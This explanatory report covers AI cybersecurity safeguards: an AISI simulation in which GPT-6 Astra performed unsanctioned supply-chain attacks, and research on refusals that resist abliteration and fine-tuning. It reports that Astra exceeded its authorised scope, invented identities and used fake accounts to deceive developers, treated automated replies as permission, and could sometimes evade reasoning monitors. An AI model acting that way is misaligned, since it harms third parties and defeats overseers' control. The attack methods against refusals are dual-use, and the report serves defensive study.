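On September 28, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by planting malicious code in software that the target uses. AISI had tested Astra before its public release, again with the cyber classifiers off but this time entirely inside a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test:

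| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then reworded the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

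Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the assignment was a legitimate security test that a useful model should accept. The harm came from how Astra carried it out. To stay within scope, a model has to check each step of its plan against what the user has authorised, and it can fail at this even if it reliably refuses requests from criminals.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, but such requests are of little use if no person is there to answer them. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, but they attacked less often.

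These results conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model. In OpenAI's own tests on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The two sets of tests may have measured different weaknesses. OpenAI modelled the ExploitGym test on the breach at Hugging Face, while AISI's simulation produced behaviour like that in its own July incident. Astra may have learned to avoid the first kind of failure without learning a general rule about staying within scope. Both organisations warn that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. AISI's figure could therefore be too high, if Astra attacked because it had detected the simulation, or OpenAI's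 zero could be too low.

OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block the kind of attack that AISI saw. Vetted customers lose some of that protection because Daybreak Blue removes the cyber filters. OpenAI separately monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and it automatically stops work that seems unauthorised. AISI's percentage is therefore not an estimate of how often a Blue customer would see such an attack. But the monitoring has weaknesses, since OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers asked it to try.

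OpenAI also advises Daybreak customers to run agents in isolated environments without open internet access and to specify which systems the agents may interact with. A team that uses an altered open-weight model needs the same limits and must do all of the monitoring itself.

### The costs of vetting

Delay is the most practical objection. Hugging Face got into OpenAI's programme only after its breach, and OpenAI warns that an incomplete application can delay or prevent access. Teams can avoid most of this delay by applying before they need help, but approved users can still be interrupted. If OpenAI's monitor pauses Astra in ChatGPT or the Codex coding product, the company may ask the user to review the action before the work continues. In the API, the task stops. A false alarm could delay an agent's overnight investigation of a break-in by hours.

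Small defenders may struggle with the contract more than with the identity check. A bank can accept uncapped liability for misuse of its credentials, but a two-person consultancy might reasonably decide not to sign, because it could lose everything if an attacker stole its credentials.

How much an excluded team loses depends on how good the alternatives are. According to AISI, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Even a few months could decide whether a defender finds a flaw before an attacker does, because one release can bring a large improvement. Astra succeeded in every completed run on a network where Sol, OpenAI's previous model, always failed.

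Vetted access also doesn't help a team that can't send data outside its own systems. It may reduce privacy, because the developer replaces some of its filters with closer monitoring of approved customers. OpenAI's terms mention access through Amazon's cloud service, which might suit an organisation that already stores its data there, but the data would still be on another company's computers.

A harder problem is that OpenAI decides who counts as a legitimate defender, and its programme terms give rejected applicants no right of appeal. It also has a financial stake, since Fortune reports that it regards defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. A competing firm, or a researcher who had criticised OpenAI, could not easily tell whether a rejection had anything to do with risk.

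OpenAI would have much the same power if it offered no special access and kept its best security capabilities to itself. Publishing the approval criteria and letting an independent body hear appeals would limit that power without admitting everyone. Customers would still depend on the company's goodwill, so Hugging Face's advice to keep an open-weight model ready applies even to approved teams.

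## Training methods meant to make refusal harder to remove

Vetted access works because the developer keeps the weights and can close an account. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights. Researchers have tried to spread refusal through longer replies, so that a single edit removes less of it. They have also tried to protect refusals during later fine-tuning and to keep hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data.

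Dombrowski and colleagues estimated a model's dangerous capability as compliance times accuracy. Longer refusals and protected fine-tuning are meant to keep compliance low after someone alters the model. Filtering the pretraining data instead lowers accuracy, so a model that has lost its refusals answers dangerous requests less accurately.

### Longer refusals

Most refusals are short and sound alike. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that this gives refusal a compact signature in the activations, which makes it easy to remove. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with extended refusals. Each refusal describes the topic neutrally, declines to help, and explains the ethical reason. The training data also included 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful.

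The researchers then abliterated the original and retrained models and gave each one 550 harmful questions.

| Share of harmful questions refused | Original | Original, abliterated | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

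The retraining itself lowered scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, by between 0.6 and 1.3 points. Abliterating the retrained models lowered scores by another 4.6 points for Llama and 5.2 for the smallest Qwen, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 points when the researchers abliterated the original models.

Some of the "refusals" may have been incoherent, because the judging model classified responses only as safe or unsafe. About 11% of the abliterated Llama's responses were incoherent. Even if all of those were counted as refusals, the Llama would still have coherently refused about 82% of the questions, so incoherence does not explain the high refusal rate.

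It is less clear that the longer replies caused the effect. The retrained models had also seen more than 4,000 additional refusals, and the paper reports no control model trained on the same prompts with short refusals. The researchers think the retrained models keep refusing because abliteration leaves harmful and harmless prompts further apart in their activations. This fits the results for the two Qwen models but not for Llama, where the distance after abliteration was 61 in the retrained model and 83 in the original, even though the original refused far less. The researchers also didn't test whether the retrained models refuse harmless requests more often, which is what a security team would most want to know.

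### Defences that work by breaking the model

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared a new defence of their own with six published ones on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four kinds of weight edit and one attack that leaves the weights alone. A classifier scored harm from 0 to 1, and the researchers combined this with measures of whether the model was still useful:

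score = (1 − harm) × the lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU score kept.

Directness is the share of responses that answer the question asked. Taking the lowest of the three measures means a defence cannot offset gibberish with a low refusal rate.

The usefulness measures changed the ranking considerably. With one defence, a small Llama model had a harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless prompts. With Truong's refusal aliases, a small Gemma model had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its responses answered the question. Each of the six previously published defences scored below the undefended version on at least two of the eight models, and one did so on five.

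The researchers' own method, INSEP, came first on average. Abliteration relies on harmful and harmless prompts having different average activations along the refusal direction. INSEP trains the model to reduce

(difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances).

Suppose the averages are 3.2 and 1.2 and each variance is 0.5. The ratio is 2² / 1 = 4. If training moves the averages to 2.3 and 2.1 without changing the variances, the ratio falls to 0.2² / 1 = 0.04, and the direction no longer separates the two groups well. Erasing the distinction entirely would also erase refusal, so other training terms keep the model refusing and answering the same requests as before.

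INSEP reduced average harm under attack on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 0.50 without a defence to 0.08. The MMLU score didn't change, and over-refusal rose from about 5% to 6%.

The evidence that the older defences fail is stronger than the evidence that INSEP works. INSEP's inventors produced this ranking using a score they designed. They ran the rival defences at their published settings, and when they later retried some with tuning, most improved, by up to 0.32 points. They did not test extended refusals, harmful fine-tuning, or an attacker who adapts to the defended model. They say INSEP makes such attacks harder but does not rule them out.

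### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can unintentionally overwrite a model's refusals, partly because refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. *GradShield* (2026) sorts defences against this by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, propose one that acts during it, called PACT. They compared a chat model with its base model on harmful prompts and listed the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised the most, such as "cannot", "but" and "assistant". PACT adds a penalty to the training loss:

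loss = task loss + λ × divergence from the original model on the safety tokens.

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can change freely on other tokens, so it can still learn the new task.

To test PACT, the researchers fine-tuned four models on ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that drew a response a judging model rated harmful, which is not the same as a refusal rate.

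| Model and task | Harmful, original | Harmful, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful, PACT | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 7.0% | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sentiment | 7.0% | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news topics | 7.0% | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 9.5% | 87.0% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
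| Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics | 16.0% | 77.0% | 4.0% | 46.4% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 0.0% | 86.0% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 79.8% |

PACT prevented most of the damage and reduced accuracy by at most about three points. Other methods were less consistent. With one of them, the rate of harmful responses was 7% in the small Llama model but 95% in the larger one.

A security team whose training data contains no harmful examples may gain little from PACT. When the researchers left out the harmful examples and trained Qwen on news topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised harmful responses only from 7% to 8%. PACT lowered them to 6%, but accuracy was 2.3 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that harmless data reduced safety much more, so a team should measure how its own data affects safety before giving up accuracy for protection.

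PACT also works only if whoever does the fine-tuning chooses to use it. A provider that fine-tunes models for customers can apply it to every customer's model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the penalty.

### Resisting deliberate fine-tuning

A defence must be built into the weights before release to work against users who won't cooperate. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to undo a safeguard and trains the model to resist them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applies this method to both refusals and hazardous knowledge, and describes it as the first to withstand the paper's own rigorous attacks.

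Outside tests were less favourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two groups that found the method struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable on unrelated tasks. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that developers of such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training updates, while outsiders have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. It also tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found the defences applied before release "largely unsuccessful".

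Some of these failures may be unavoidable. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues that safeguards that work by slowing harmful fine-tuning have fundamental limits. It recommends research into cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture instead.

### Keeping knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the loss of a safeguard matter less by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents with a keyword list, and in one version they used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents from the final training phase to remove. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

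The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original question set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a stricter format that hid the answer choices, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills.

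These models had no instruction tuning and therefore no refusal rates to compare, so the test was whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid one of the leading safeguards of that kind.

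A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. Adding a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination withstood the researchers' strongest test.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier project, Safety Pretraining, which had filtered out toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency to comply with harmful requests can arise without any particular document.

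### Safety pretraining after abliteration

The same project released a series of models with 1.7 billion parameters that add one safety measure at a time. Besides filtering, the measures include rewriting unsafe text as educational material, tagging harmful passages and adding dialogues that contain refusals. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models to find out which measures still work after a refusal direction is removed. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the removal.

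Before the edit, the model trained on filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other model, but it answered many of them afterwards. The model with all the measures still refused most harmful prompts after the edit and changed the least of the six. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout. A high refusal rate at release is therefore a poor guide to how well refusals will survive an edit.

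The edit in this study may have been fairly weak, however. It didn't reduce refusals at all in an ordinary Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. When Brugere and colleagues attacked the same model without a defence, it scored only 0.34 on their combined scale, which suggests that it had become much more harmful. The full recipe might do worse against a stronger edit. The Safety Pretraining models also had no consistent advantage against fine-tuning, so resistance to this edit doesn't establish resistance to other kinds of alteration.

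### Why filtering is harder in cybersecurity

O'Brien and colleagues could count filtering as a success if it removed one area of biology and left other subjects intact. In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the knowledge that a filter would remove. To confirm that a patch works, a defender has to know which input triggered the flaw, and an attacker would start from the same input. A keyword filter that removed documents about exploits would also remove security advisories, incident reports and hardening guides.

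A more precise classifier wouldn't solve this, because the same document can help both attackers and defenders. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information in general, where developers want to control what a model does for its users rather than what it knows. The paper still considers filtering the safer option because later safeguards are weak.

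Filtering might also remove less attacking skill than expected. Many software flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, and a model that understands code well enough to fix them has much of what it needs to find them. When Wallace and colleagues tried to make an OpenAI model better at breaking into systems, it failed more because it wasted time and misused tools than because it lacked security knowledge. A security agent also reads documentation and published descriptions of flaws as it works, and filtered models can use information they are given.

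Developers could make two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a full one for vetted users. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a developer could add the missing material back without starting from scratch, while an attacker would find this quite expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another method, in which the developer confines the sensitive knowledge to a small set of weights during training and deletes those weights from the public copy.

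Either approach would bring back the problems of vetting. Hugging Face investigated its breach with a public open-weight model on its own machines. If that model had lacked knowledge of attacks, it might have given the investigators wrong answers instead of refusals, and no change to its refusals would have helped.

### Durability when someone holds the weights

Researchers often express tamper resistance as a number of training updates. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines it for a model with weights θ and an attack method *A* as

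τ(θ; *A*) = the smallest *t* for which the expected loss after *t* updates is at most ε,

where the loss measures how badly the model does on the attacker's data, and ε is the level that counts as success. As the title indicates, taking information out of a model doesn't guarantee a large τ. One plausible reason is that a model can learn a missing subject quickly if it already knows related ones, which would be a particular concern for a model that is good at programming.

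The value of τ also depends on *A*, which the developer doesn't choose. Resistance to 10,000 updates of one kind is weak evidence of resistance to a method that nobody tried. A model's resistance depends on the working method that takes the least effort, and testing can only give an upper limit on that effort.

Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep experimenting on them, while the developer acts only once, before release, and can't repair copies already in circulation. If each independent attempt to remove refusal had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

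O'Brien and colleagues question whether their result is enough, since they concede that 10,000 fine-tuning updates is not very many. Their runs took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run 100 updates can usually run thousands. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good data. Earlier researchers spent over $200,000 on the datasets and questions used in these tests, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and help from experts.

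A safeguard that is expensive to remove would stop many individuals, but only one person has to pay if they publish the result. If someone spent $50,000 restoring a capability and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be $5 per person. A durable safeguard therefore has to cost more to remove than anyone with a reason to share the result would spend, and more than switching to a similarly capable model without such a safeguard.

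Refusals that are hard to remove would also constrain defenders. After abliteration, the Llama model with extended refusals still refused over 90% of harmful questions and had lost some general knowledge. If it had also refused legitimate security work, a team would have had little chance of correcting that with abliteration. Developers who make refusals harder to remove therefore have more need to get them right before release.
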